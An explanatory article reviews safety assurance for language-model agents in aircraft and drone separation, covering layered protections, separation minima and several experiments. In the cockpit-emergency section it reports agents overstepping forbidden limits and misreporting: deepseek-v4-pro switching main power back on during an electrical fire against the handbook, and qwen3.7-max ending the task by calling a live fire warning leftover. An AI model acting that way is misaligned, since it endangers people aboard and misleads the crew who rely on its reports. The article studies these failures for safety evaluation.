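# Safety assurance for language-model agents in safety-critical coordination, with aircraft separation as the main case

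## Aircraft separation, language-model agents and safety assurance

Aircraft separation is the practice of keeping aircraft far enough apart that they do not collide. Air traffic controllers watch aircraft positions on a radar display and tell pilots, mostly by voice radio, to climb, descend, turn or change speed. Researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents could do part of this work. A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model takes in information about a situation, chooses actions and issues them through tools or messages. Safety assurance is the engineering work of showing, before a system enters service, that its risk is acceptably low.

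Aviation has a high safety standard. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a current rate of about one mid-air collision per 650 million flight hours for jet transport aircraft. That is nearly a hundred times lower than in 1970, although traffic has grown eightfold. The record owes much to layered protections, several of which must fail before two aircraft collide.

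### The three layers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) calls these layers strategic conflict management (traffic planning), separation provision (tactical control) and collision avoidance (onboard).

Traffic planning happens mostly before take-off. Airspace designers lay out routes, airlines file flight plans, and traffic managers match the number of flights to what the airports and airspace can handle. Planning also includes the rule on cruising levels, under which eastbound aircraft fly at odd thousands of feet and westbound aircraft at even thousands, so head-on traffic is normally a thousand feet apart before a controller gives any instructions.

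In September 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced an AI planning tool called SMART around Washington, D.C. According to FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace*, the agency wants it to help staff "plan hours, days and even weeks ahead", and staff are supposed to review each suggestion before acting on it. A local congressman objected to an "unproven AI air traffic control system". The head of the company that builds SMART replied in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026) that the tool serves traffic managers and that human controllers still keep the planes apart. Much of this disagreement is about whether SMART belongs to the planning layer or the separation layer. The layer matters because people usually have hours to reject a bad suggestion about next week's routes, while a controller with two converging aircraft has minutes.

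In tactical control, each controller is responsible for a block of airspace called a sector and looks for conflicts, situations in which aircraft may come closer than the rules allow. ICAO divides the job into four repeating steps: detect the conflict, work out a solution, communicate it, and check that the aircraft carry it out. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Mallard, a rules-based planning agent that is not a language model. Mallard considers every aircraft in the sector and every one due within 15 minutes, a horizon chosen to match normal practice.

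Onboard collision avoidance acts mainly in the final minute before a possible collision. Large airliners carry TCAS, whose designated successor is ACAS X. TCAS projects both aircraft forward at constant velocity. If the time to closest approach and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, it compares a standard climb with a standard descent, assuming the pilots take five seconds to respond. It selects the direction that gives the larger vertical gap, then the mildest manoeuvre that achieves the required gap. It then issues a resolution advisory, which instructs the pilots to climb, descend, or limit a climb or descent already under way. Katz and colleagues cite modelling in which TCAS cuts the risk of a mid-air collision about eightfold when only one of the two aircraft carries it.

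ICAO's concept leaves collision avoidance systems out of the calculation of how safe tactical separation is, so that eightfold reduction can't be counted in favour of whatever controls traffic in the layer above. The concept also requires collision avoidance and tactical separation to be independent but compatible. An agent that proposes clearances therefore has to be safe enough without TCAS.

### Minima and clearances

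A separation minimum is the smallest horizontal or vertical distance allowed between two aircraft. It depends on the airspace and the quality of the radar. For en-route traffic below 60,000 feet, the FAA's *Section 5. Radar Separation* sets a horizontal minimum of 5 nautical miles (9.3 kilometres), or 3 nautical miles (5.6 kilometres) in designated areas with good surveillance at or below 23,000 feet. The FAA's *Section 5. Altitude Assignment and Verification* sets a vertical minimum of 1,000 feet for most traffic up to 41,000 feet, and generally 2,000 feet for traffic at higher altitudes.

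Airservices Australia's *separation standards* require controllers to keep aircraft separated "vertically or horizontally", so one airliner can legally pass directly over another with 1,000 feet between them. A loss of separation occurs only when two aircraft are inside both the vertical and horizontal minima.

Aircraft that have lost separation may still be miles apart. A near mid-air collision is a much closer encounter, and each study sets its own threshold for it. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (Aziz and Wei, 2026) uses 500 feet for a near mid-air collision and a default of 5 nautical miles for loss of separation, about sixty times as far. A system can have few near mid-air collisions but many losses of separation, so neither count should be used in place of the other.

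Controllers maintain these distances by issuing clearances, which are instructions or permissions to an aircraft, such as "climb and maintain 36,000 feet". FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2023) describes a clearance as an authorisation meant to prevent collision "between known aircraft", and adds that it is "predicated on known traffic". A clearance based on an incomplete or outdated traffic picture can therefore follow every rule and still send an aircraft into another one. An aircraft also may not fly the clearance it is issued, because the pilot in command keeps final authority over the aircraft and may be unable to comply. The controller then has to find an alternative.

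### Why separation is a coordination task

Whether a clearance is safe depends on what other aircraft are doing. A clearance to climb, given to the same aircraft in the same words, is routine if the new level is empty and dangerous if another aircraft is climbing to it.

Aviation has several ways to coordinate such actions. Odd and even cruising levels are a convention that everyone follows, so nobody has to negotiate. Where no convention applies, a single party decides. ICAO calls this party the separator and requires that it be clearly identified before separation starts. The role can be delegated temporarily, for instance from a controller to a pilot, but the condition that ends the delegation must be known in advance. In the last minute before a possible collision, onboard systems that can exchange data transmit to each other the direction of the manoeuvre they are giving their pilots.

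Agreement between two aircraft does not ensure safety either, and a program that can solve any two-aircraft problem may still be unfit to run a sector. Kent and colleagues point out that resolving one conflict can create a worse one further along, for example when an aircraft moves sideways out of one path and into a third aircraft's. Their agent therefore simulates the whole sector again after every change it considers.

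### What a language model brings with it

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text. Given a piece of text called a prompt, it computes a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Surrounding software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. To make an agent, developers put the model inside a program that writes the current situation into the prompt and turns the reply into an action, such as a radio message or a command to other software. This is attractive because controllers and pilots already work in language, and the model can handle requests that nobody programmed it to handle.

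A safety engineer will find several things wrong with it as a component.

A language model's output is usually sampled, so the same prompt can yield different replies. For this reason, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) ran every condition three times in *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, which had nine models play the controller in a recorded flight. Developers can remove most of the variation by having the software take the likeliest token each time, but the model then repeats its wrong answers too.

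No specification describes how a language model gets from prompt to reply. TCAS follows written rules, so an engineer can trace an advisory back to the rule that produced it. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers adjusted during training, and no document lists what it will do in a given situation. Kent and colleagues raise the same objection to controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error in simulation), which they say perform well but are opaque and hard to verify.

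Changing a prompt's wording can affect a language model's replies in ways that are hard to foresee. When Ghazanfari and colleagues added more rules to the prompt, including some written to suppress errors that a pilot had spotted, the replies became less like the real controller's. According to Katz and colleagues, the effects of changing a rule or parameter in TCAS can be so hard to predict that even small changes need extensive analysis before approval. Rewording a prompt can also have unpredictable effects, but anyone with access can do it in a minute.

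The model's information also stops at the moment the software builds the prompt. An aircraft at 450 knots covers an eighth of a nautical mile every second, and the position in the prompt does not move with it. The agent can fetch new data through a tool, but that data starts to age as well. (In the test by Ghazanfari and colleagues the prompts held no live traffic at all, and they regard this as a main reason why better prompting could take the models little further.)

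Finally, response time varies. In the same test, median times ranged from 0.26 seconds for the fastest model to 1.74 seconds for the slowest, on replies about as long as a radio call. Half of each model's replies take longer than its median, and these slower replies matter most for a system with a deadline.

### Average accuracy and safety

Measuring how often such an agent is right helps in choosing between models, but a safety engineer learns surprisingly little from the result.

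Safety depends on which errors an agent makes, in what circumstances, and what can prevent each error from causing a collision. Suppose an agent issues 1,000 clearances a day and 99.9 per cent of them are correct, so it makes one mistake a day. If the mistake is a wrong radio frequency, the pilot will probably notice and ask. If it is a climb through another aircraft's level, there may be no time to ask. A second agent could have the same 99.9 per cent accuracy but make only mistakes of the second kind, so accuracy alone can't distinguish the two agents.

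Stable averages can mislead in the same way. Ghazanfari and colleagues found that their models' average scores hardly changed from run to run. But the individual replies, which pilots act on, can change even when the average over a whole conversation does not.

Engineers in hazardous industries write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Test scores can be part of the evidence. Somebody with authority also has to accept the argument, and the legal route to acceptance is incomplete for automated separation. *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2* (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, 2025), a NASA study, found no basis in regulation for authorising aircraft operators to rely on automation as their means of separation.

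### Aircraft A and aircraft B

A single encounter shows where the difficulties lie. Aircraft A is flying east and aircraft B is flying west, straight towards each other, both at 35,000 feet and 450 knots (nautical miles per hour). They are 40 nautical miles apart. The minimum separation is 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically.

B should not normally be at 35,000 feet, which is an eastbound level. The FAA's rules allow exceptions for traffic, weather or the limits of the aircraft, generally with prior approval from the other controllers affected. In this example, weather has put B at this level.

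The aircraft close at 900 knots, or 15 miles a minute. At that rate, they will close the remaining 35 miles and reach the 5-mile minimum in 140 seconds.

| Time | Distance apart | What happens if nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 40 miles | The conflict is already well developed |
| 100 seconds | 15 miles | The last minute before collision begins |
| 140 seconds | 5 miles | Loss of separation |
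| 160 seconds | 0 miles | Collision |

This is late for tactical control. With a full 15 minutes' warning, the controller would have known about the conflict when A and B were 225 miles apart. The layers also overlap in this encounter, because the final minute, when onboard systems are most active, starts 40 seconds before the aircraft lose separation.

At time zero, a language-model agent proposes that aircraft A climb 1,000 feet to 36,000 feet. This is a sensible suggestion that a human controller might make. Is it safe to send?

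That depends first on whether the agent's assumptions are true. It has assumed that B is level at 35,000 feet and will stay there, that A is light enough to climb, and that the positions in its prompt are recent. B may have begun climbing ten seconds ago, after the software built the prompt.

The climb may be unsafe even if the facts are right. At 36,000 feet, A will be flying east at a level meant for westbound traffic, where another aircraft may be coming the other way. The climb also produces exactly the 1,000 feet of separation that the rules require, so if A levels off early, the separation will be too small.

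A must also complete the climb in time. At 1,000 feet a minute, the climb takes 60 of the 140 seconds. The other 80 must cover the model's reply, any checks on it, the radio call, the pilots' acknowledgement and the start of the climb. If A has climbed only 800 feet when the distance reaches 5 miles, it has lost separation, even if the plan was sound.

The climb also has to be compatible with the instructions given to other aircraft. Suppose a second controller or agent has noticed the same conflict and cleared B to climb to 36,000 feet. Either climb would have worked if the other aircraft had stayed level, but together they put A and B back at the same height, still closing at 15 miles a minute, with less time left.

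## Experiments with language models as air traffic controllers

In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (2024), Andriuškevičius and Sun put language models in charge of simulated encounters much like the one between A and B. A program connected each model to BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator, and the model had to resolve the conflict without human help. The best configuration resolved all but one of 120 imminent conflicts, some of which involved four aircraft.

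The agent's prompt described the task and listed several tools, which are functions the model can call by name. One tool returned the position, heading, altitude and speed of every aircraft. Another returned the pairs of aircraft in conflict, with the distance and time of their closest approach and the time left before loss of separation. The model could also send commands to aircraft, or let the simulation run for a while and then check what had changed. The software added each result to the prompt, and the model then either called another tool or finished.

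In one three-aircraft conflict, the agent fetched the traffic data, checked each pair and turned one aircraft to a heading of 225 degrees. It checked again, found that a conflict remained, sent a second aircraft down 2,000 feet, and checked once more before it stopped.

Some configurations also had an experience library, a database of notes on conflicts the agent had already resolved. After each conflict, the language model wrote a short description of it and sorted its own commands into "do" and "don't". The notes gave relative values ("descend 2,000 feet") and left out callsigns so that they would apply to other aircraft. When a new conflict arose, the agent described it in words and retrieved the note with the most similar description. The sorting rule was crude because it counted a command as helpful if it removed at least one conflicting pair. A turn that removed one conflict and created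 another would have counted as helpful, though Kent and colleagues warn about such knock-on conflicts.

The simulator also did much of the difficult work. It found the conflicts and calculated the time left, so the model only had to choose how to resolve them. The model's commands went straight to the simulated aircraft, with no pilot to mishear them or reply that the aircraft was too heavy to climb. The 120 scenarios are far too few to draw any conclusions about the failure rates that aviation works with.

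Andriuškevičius and Sun built both a single agent and a team in which a planner wrote the solution, an executor turned it into commands and a verifier checked the outcome. *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, by Xue, Verma and colleagues, reports that the best configuration was a single agent running GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI. It adds that the experiment provided little information about the quality of the solutions, such as how much extra distance the aircraft flew.

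### Training a small model to keep drones apart

GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, and it performed the task using only its original training and the prompt. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction*, Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen-Math-7B, specifically to keep delivery drones apart by changing their speed.

The simulated airspace lies over Frisco, Texas, where 20 to 30 drones fly along routes that merge at two points and cross at another. At every time step, a drone can accelerate, hold its speed or decelerate. It has information about the two closest drones ahead of it if they are within 1,000 metres, or 750 metres for the weaker of the two drone types.

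Drone companies publish little data on how their aircraft avoid each other, so Sharifi and colleagues wrote if-then rules and ran them in BlueSky. A drone far from a junction, for example, slows down if another is close ahead and speeds up if another is close behind. In under ten minutes, this produced more than 38,000 situations, each paired with the action the rules prescribed. Software then turned the numbers into English, so that a distance of 1,775 metres became "very safe". The labels come from the if-then rules, not from decisions by controllers or pilots, although Sharifi and colleagues call the data "human-aligned".

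Fine-tuning means continuing the training of an existing model on examples of one task. Adjusting all seven billion weights takes a great deal of memory. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. Take a matrix W with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns of weights, 16 million numbers in all. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, B (4,000 by 8) and A (8 by 4,000), multiplied by a fixed factor s:

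W′ = W + s·BA

Training changes only the 64,000 numbers in A and B. Sharifi and colleagues used a rank of 8, but the size of W here is only an example.

They trained two versions of the model, both with LoRA. For one they used supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model a situation and raises the probability of the prescribed action. For the other they used group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. The model gives several answers to the same prompt, four in this case, and a formula scores each one. An answer's advantage is its score minus the average score of its group:

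advantage = score − group average

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, with a limit on how far the model can move in one step. Suppose one answer names the right action and scores 0.5, and the other three are wrong and score −0.5. The group average is −0.25, so the right answer has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the right action from that prompt. (The actual score also rewards the expected wording, which this example leaves out.)

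GRPO again counted the action that the rules prescribed as correct. Neither version learned from whether the drones came close to each other.

On situations held out from training, the original model named the prescribed action 27 per cent of the time. Choosing at random among the three actions would have scored about 33 per cent. The figure rose to 88 per cent with supervised fine-tuning and to 53 per cent with GRPO.

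Sharifi and colleagues then let the models fly. In each of three traffic scenarios, a language model controlled ten drones and the rule set controlled the rest. These are the average numbers of near mid-air collisions per run, over ten runs:

| Scenario | Encounter between | Original model | Supervised | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Two model-controlled drones | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| A | A model-controlled and a rule-controlled drone | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
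| B | Two model-controlled drones | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| B | A model-controlled and a rule-controlled drone | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| C | Two model-controlled drones | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| C | A model-controlled and a rule-controlled drone | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

Supervised fine-tuning cut the total from 3.5 to 1.0 in scenario A, from 3.4 to 1.9 in B and from 4.0 to 1.9 in C. These are large improvements, but the starting point was very poor, and between 23 and 48 per cent of the drones under the supervised model still failed to finish without a near mid-air collision, depending on the scenario. The model picks the prescribed action 88 per cent of the time, but it must choose at every time step, so it has many chances to be wrong.

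The GRPO model did well when its drones met each other, and in scenario C it had the fewest near mid-air collisions of this kind. But in B and C it had at least as many near mid-air collisions with rule-controlled drones as the original model. This comparison is a little unfair to GRPO, because the original model's flights often ended early in a near mid-air collision, which left less time to meet other drones. The differences are also small for ten runs. Still, the results suggest that GRPO taught the drones to keep clear mainly of drones running the same model, which would be a serious weakness in airspace that several operators share.

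Sharifi and colleagues do not state how close two drones must come to count as a near mid-air collision, so readers cannot compare their counts with those of other studies. They trained the language model to imitate a set of rules, but did not test how those rules perform when they control every drone. It is therefore unclear what is gained by using the model instead of the rules.

Speed was a problem even for a model of this size. The original model took about 0.2 seconds to produce a short answer for one drone, and the time grew in proportion to the number of drones, so thirty drones would take about six seconds. To save time, Sharifi and colleagues cut every answer off at ten tokens, which leaves no room for the model to reason in words first. They also warn that a fine-tuned model can slip back towards its original behaviour when the prompt differs in format from the training prompts.

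### Two models with separate jobs

Xue and colleagues at NASA divided the work between a communication agent and a deconfliction model. The communication agent turns an instruction in ordinary English into a command that the BlueSky simulator can execute. Given "lower the altitude of the colliding aircraft Conflict1 to around 27000 feet", it should produce "ALT Conflict1 27000". It first searches BlueSky's documentation for relevant passages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One model call then chooses the command, and another fills in the numbers.

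Qwen2.5-7B got 71 per cent of instructions right with this arrangement, compared with 43 per cent when it had to do everything in one step. Splitting the job had not helped GPT-4o in 2024, perhaps because a larger model has less to gain from simpler steps.

The accuracy figure doesn't show how the remaining instructions went wrong. The simulator harmlessly rejects a misspelt command, but it carries out a well-formed command with the wrong altitude.

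The deconfliction model is GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It had to steer one aircraft to a waypoint past five others, choosing at each step to turn left or right by 22.5 or 45 degrees or to keep its heading. A separate calculation detected conflicts, and the model acted only when there was one. Xue and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning, with a large penalty for coming too close to another aircraft and small penalties for turning sharply or straying from the route.

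They also trained an ordinary neural network on the same task, a comparison that the drone study lacked. Each system then flew 1,000 test episodes:

| System | Reached the waypoint without a collision |
|---|---|
| Untrained neural network (in effect, random choices) | 64.3% |
| Untrained GPT-2 | 65.9% |
| Trained GPT-2 | 94.8% |
| Trained neural network | 96.1% |

Random choices succeed almost two times in three, so failure rates are more informative than success rates. Training cut GPT-2's failures from 34.1 per cent to 5.2 per cent, or about 52 of the 1,000 episodes. The ordinary network did slightly better and made fewer unnecessary turns, with about 12,000 trainable parameters against GPT-2's more than seven million. The abstract's figure of "up to 96.1%" for the deconfliction agent is the ordinary network's score. GPT-2 peaked after about 18,000 training episodes and got worse after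 20,000, while the ordinary network improved steadily to about 100,000.

So the language model brought no advantage in keeping aircraft apart. Xue and colleagues value it for its ability to talk to people, and they intend such agents for simulation, training and trying out new ideas, not as replacements for certified controllers. However, they evaluated the two agents separately, so it remains unknown how often a chosen manoeuvre would end up as a correct command.

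### Sounding like a controller

Simulated aircraft accept commands in a fixed format, but real controllers work mostly by talking. Ghazanfari and colleagues tested whether language models can handle this communication. They used a recorded sightseeing flight in a small Cessna, from Palo Alto around San Francisco Bay and back. The transcript contains 36 exchanges with several controllers. Software gave each model the pilot's transmissions one at a time, and the model replied as the controller.

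Six of the nine models were older open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Mixtral-8x7B and three sizes of Qwen2.5. The other three, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were much newer commercial models.

Ghazanfari and colleagues wrote five prompts, ranging from a few lines that assign the role of controller to a long script with set answers for particular calls. They tested each prompt with and without a full transcript of a different flight as an example, and filled the conversation history with either the model's own earlier replies or what the real controller had said. With three repetitions of every combination, the experiment produced 540 conversations and 19,440 turns.

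They scored the replies with ROUGE-L, an automatic measure of how closely two texts match in words and word order, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also had a language model, GPT-5.5, mark replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. To save money, they gave it only the 25 replies in each condition that were most similar to the real controller's, 4,500 in all, so its marks show the models at their best. A human expert then marked 180 of the same replies.

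| Criterion | Judge, 4,500 replies | Judge, 180 replies | Human, the same 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Callsign handling | about 4.1 | 4.43 | 4.86 |
| Conciseness | about 4.1 | 4.34 | 4.51 |
| Operational correctness | about 2.1 | 2.89 | 3.79 |

The models used callsigns properly and kept their transmissions short, but they often gave the pilot wrong instructions. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 4.24 for callsigns and 2.86 for correctness.

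The human's marks are higher than the judge's throughout, by almost a full point on correctness. They can only be compared with the judge's marks for the same 180 replies, because the judge had rated half of those replies highly, which makes the sample's average higher than that of the 4,500. A reader who trusts the human will conclude that the models were mediocre at the job rather than hopeless.

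But the human was a single expert who could see the judge's marks while assigning their own, and some of the expert's generous marks are hard to defend. In one exchange near Oakland, the pilot was looking for a helicopter that the controller had pointed out. The real controller then reported that it was no longer a factor. Gemma-2-9B instead announced traffic inbound to "runway 31 left", which nobody had mentioned. The judge gave the reply 1 out of 5 overall, while the human gave it 5, including full marks for not inventing information. It is a safety concern that a fluent reply can get past an expert like this, because a controller supervising such an agent would have to catch the same errors in real time.

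In another case, a pilot about to land at Palo Alto told the tower he would make a full stop. Gemma-2-9B answered "taxi to the run-up via zulu", an instruction for an aircraft on the ground. Both raters gave that reply the lowest mark for correctness and safety. The same words appear in the transcript of the other flight used as an example.

The example flight taught the models style. It raised the ROUGE-L scores of eight of the nine models but barely changed the judge's overall marks.

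A model can score low on correctness without reasoning badly about traffic. The real controllers could see the other aircraft. One warned a pilot about a helicopter a mile ahead at 600 feet, and another advised against practice landings at Hayward because of flocks of birds on both runways. A model given only the conversation can only omit such warnings or invent them. The 2024 agent could request the position of every aircraft, so it faced a much fairer test of judgement. This difference largely explains how an older model could solve 119 of 120 conflicts while newer ones struggled with a sightseeing flight.

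### How errors build up in a conversation

The fifth prompt, the longest and most heavily scripted, produced the worst replies. With the example flight included and the model's own replies in the history, it scored 0.159 on ROUGE-L, compared with about 0.24 for the three lightest prompts.

Ghazanfari and colleagues traced most of this drop to the conversation history. Under the fifth prompt, a model would at some point reply only "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction. That reply then became part of the history, which made another "Roger" more likely. Performance fell within the first ten exchanges and never recovered. In one conversation, the model said "Roger" three times in a row and failed to hand the pilot over to Hayward tower. When the software replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the model gave the correct handoff at the same point, and the average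 score for the fifth prompt rose to 0.224.

The prompt itself probably caused some of the errors. It prescribes a bare "Roger" for more than a dozen kinds of call, including a pilot's readback of "at or below 1400". On the recorded flight, the controller answered that call by ending radar service and sending the pilot to Hayward tower. A model that followed the prompt exactly would have missed the handoff. But the prompt's instructions were the same with both kinds of history, so the repeated "Roger" must have caused much of the problem.

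Correct history also had a drawback. The real controller's transmissions contain wind and air pressure readings, and models that saw them began to give readings with invented values. The judge's mark for not inventing things fell from 2.9 to 2.4. An invented pressure reading is dangerous because pilots use it to set their altimeters, and a wrong value makes the altimeter show the wrong height.

The experiment fixed the pilot's side of the conversation, so the pilot could not query a strange instruction. Ghazanfari and colleagues think their test therefore understates the consequences of early errors, since real pilots would ask for clarification and take up more time on the radio. The test could also overstate those consequences, because a pilot's question would give the model a chance to correct itself. Only a test with a responsive pilot can settle this, and it should cover more than one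 flight in one region.

Llama-3.1-8B, run on a local graphics processor, was the fastest model in this test but scored only 1.74 for correctness, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, accessed over the internet, was the slowest and scored 2.68. Ghazanfari and colleagues conclude that current models should not be used in the control loop, but could draft routine transmissions for a human controller, help in training simulators or screen recorded conversations.

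### Agents that read a warning and act against it

Live data could fill in the missing traffic picture, but evidence from the cockpit suggests that it won't be enough on its own. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on emergency procedures in two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the Piper PA-44-180. These procedures are not traffic control, but the tests show what recent models do when they can look up the facts themselves.

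The model acts as the pilot who monitors the aircraft's systems while another pilot flies. It can use tools to read instruments and warnings and to operate switches, and the simulated aircraft responds. The 73 tasks include restarting a failed engine and dealing with an electrical fire. The correct steps and 259 safety constraints come from the manufacturers' handbooks. A run succeeds only if the model achieves every goal and breaks no constraints. A violation fails the run even if the model later reverses its effects.

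Yuan and colleagues ran 12 models three times on every task. The best, GPT-5.6-sol, succeeded in 72.6 per cent of runs, and the weakest, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, in 12.3 per cent. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in all three attempts on only 53.4 per cent of the tasks. In two-thirds of the failed runs, the model achieved the critical goals, such as restarting the engine, but left out some of the remaining steps.

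The electrical fire in the Cessna was one of the hardest tasks, and nine of the 12 models never succeeded at it. In one run, deepseek-v4-pro left the standby battery on, although the handbook procedure requires it to be off. The model reasoned that the battery "should probably stay in ARM for normal operation", and the simulated fire kept burning as a result. It then checked the warning panel five times, and the panel showed an electrical fire each time, but the model wrote that the warning "might just stay lit until we reset things". It opened the cabin vents and switched the main power back on, both of which the handbook forbids until the fire is out, and ended the task with the warning still active.

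Another model, qwen3.7-max, read the fire warning and ended the task on its next turn. In another passage, it described the warning as left over from a fire that was already out.

These models had the correct information in their prompts but produced reasons to disregard it. A traffic agent could similarly read that B is climbing, conclude that the reading must be out of date, and clear A to climb anyway. More frequent radar updates would not help with this error.

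It is unclear how common such errors are in the best models. The examples come from a close reading of 557 failed runs by four models that return their reasoning as text, and GPT-5.6-sol was not one of the four. In the most common pattern, found in 54.4 per cent of those runs, the model acted inconsistently without giving a reason, usually by omitting a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind.

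### What newer models might change

The five experiments used models of very different ages, and they differ just as much in what the models could see.

| Study | Most advanced models tested | What the model could see |
|---|---|---|
| Andriuškevičius and Sun | GPT-4o | All traffic and conflicts, on request |
| Sharifi and colleagues | Qwen-Math-7B | The two nearest drones ahead |
| Xue and colleagues | GPT-2 for deconfliction, Qwen2.5-7B for commands | Positions and speeds of other aircraft (GPT-2); an instruction and the simulator's manual (Qwen2.5-7B) |
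| Ghazanfari and colleagues | GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | The conversation only |
| Yuan and colleagues | GPT-5.6-sol | Cockpit instruments and warnings, on request |

All of these scores may understate what language models can do now. The two training studies used small models because they are cheap to train and run, so their results are weak evidence about the strongest systems. The models tested in the Bay Area study were all older than GPT-5.5, the model that judged them. A current model with full traffic data could well get a perfect score on the same 120 conflicts used in the 2024 experiment.

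In the Bay Area test, the three commercial models averaged 2.71 for correctness, against 1.74 for the six open-weight models. Size alone did not explain the difference, since the largest open-weight model, Mixtral-8x7B, was also the worst, often because it wrote explanations instead of radio calls.

The cockpit results suggest that some errors will fade more slowly than others as models improve. Yuan and colleagues found several mistakes for which at least three of the four closely studied models gave the same sensible-sounding reason. With an engine on fire in the Piper, for instance, models closed the cowl flap, which lets cooling air past the engine, and gave the reason that this would starve the fire, but the handbook says to open it. Yuan and colleagues compared the 20 tasks of the types in which these shared misconceptions appeared with 20 others that were about equally hard for the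 weakest models. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 80 per cent of runs on the comparison tasks but only 40 per cent on the tasks with shared misconceptions.

Those mistakes may be simpler to fix by adding reference material to the prompt than by using a better model. Yuan and colleagues deliberately gave the models no handbook or checklist, so the models had to rely on what they had learned in training. An agent with the relevant page in its prompt might do much better on these particular tasks, provided that it follows the page even when the page contradicts its general knowledge.

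## How much authority the model is given

The agent that resolved 119 of 120 conflicts in 2024 sent its commands straight to simulated aircraft. Ghazanfari and colleagues would let a language model draft routine radio calls, which a human controller would then use or discard. The same model could do either job, but if it proposed a climb through an occupied level, the simulated aircraft would climb, while a controller would have a chance to delete the draft.

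A safety engineer therefore needs to know where a model's output goes as well as how often it is right. Proposals for air traffic control give the model roughly four roles, listed here from least to most authority. The "solver" in the table is a conventional program that calculates ways to resolve a conflict and checks them against the traffic.

| Role | What the model receives | What it may output | What a wrong output can do | What needs assurance |
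|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating | Speech or text from a controller or pilot | A command or record in a fixed format | Put a wrong callsign, level or heading into other software | The translation matches what the person meant |
| Advising | Traffic, weather or radio data | A warning or suggestion to a person | Miss a danger, or distract people with false alarms | Both error rates are low enough, and people respond sensibly to warnings |
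| Choosing | The solver's checked options and the controller's preferences | The number of one option, or a ranking | Pick a poor or expired option, or reject them all | The solver's check is sound and still holds when the aircraft acts |
| Issuing | The traffic picture and pilots' messages | A clearance | Send one aircraft into another | Every clearance is safe, timely and compatible with the others |

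### Translating between people and software

Separation software can't use a spoken instruction until something turns it into data. In a Delft University of Technology thesis, *Structured Command Extraction from Air Traffic Control Communications Using Large Language Models*, Mekerishvili (2025) studied using language models to do this. For example, an instruction to climb to 36,000 feet becomes a record with fields for the callsign, the type of command, the value and the unit.

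The model can create a hazard even though it makes no decisions about traffic. If a controller clears aircraft A to 36,000 feet and the model records 26,000, A's pilots will still climb correctly because they heard the real instruction. But the conflict-detection software will predict that A will descend, and may give no warning about another aircraft at 36,000 feet. A wrong callsign would be worse, because the software would then make wrong predictions about two aircraft.

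A translating model has more authority when its output goes to an aircraft than when it goes into a record. The communication agent that Xue and colleagues built sent its commands to a simulator. If it were connected to real aircraft, it would in effect be issuing clearances. In voice control, pilots repeat each clearance and the controller listens for mistakes. A translating model needs a similar check, such as a display that shows the controller the finished command before it takes effect.

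### Warnings at an airport without a tower

At an airport without a control tower, pilots announce their positions on a shared radio frequency and work out the landing order among themselves. *Towards Automated Air Traffic Safety Assessment Around Non-Towered Airports* (Darrell, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can recognise danger from these calls.

The study used 100 artificial scenarios for Half Moon Bay Airport in California, six of them as worked examples in the prompts. The other 94 included 31 normal scenarios and 63 that contained a danger, such as two aircraft approaching the same runway or a pilot who failed to announce a position. Each model received the radio transcript and a weather report, but not aircraft positions, and had to label the situation "nominal" or "danger" and give a one-sentence reason.

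Darrell and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt on each of six models. These are the results for each model's best version:

| Model | Missed dangers, out of 63 | False alarms, out of 31 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 (0%) | 10 (32.3%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 (1.6%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 (3.2%) | 2 (6.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 6 (9.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6 (9.5%) | 0 (0%) |
| Mistral-7B | 9 (14.3%) | 0 (0%) |

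GPT-5.4 missed nothing in the test, but it may not be the safest adviser in real traffic because it raises so many false alarms. Two-thirds of the test scenarios were dangerous, while real traffic is mostly uneventful. Suppose that 10 situations in every 1,000 are dangerous. At the rates in the table, GPT-5.4 would catch all ten and raise about 320 false alarms in the other 990, so 97 per cent of its warnings would be false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 would raise about 64 false alarms, and about one in eight of its warnings would be real. Pilots who hear that many false warnings will probably start to ignore the real ones too.

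The table also overstates the models' performance, because Darrell and colleagues picked each model's best prompt using the same 94 scenarios. The choice of prompt made a large difference for Mistral-7B. It missed nine of the 63 dangers when it reasoned step by step without worked examples, but its published scores imply that it missed 60 when six examples were added.

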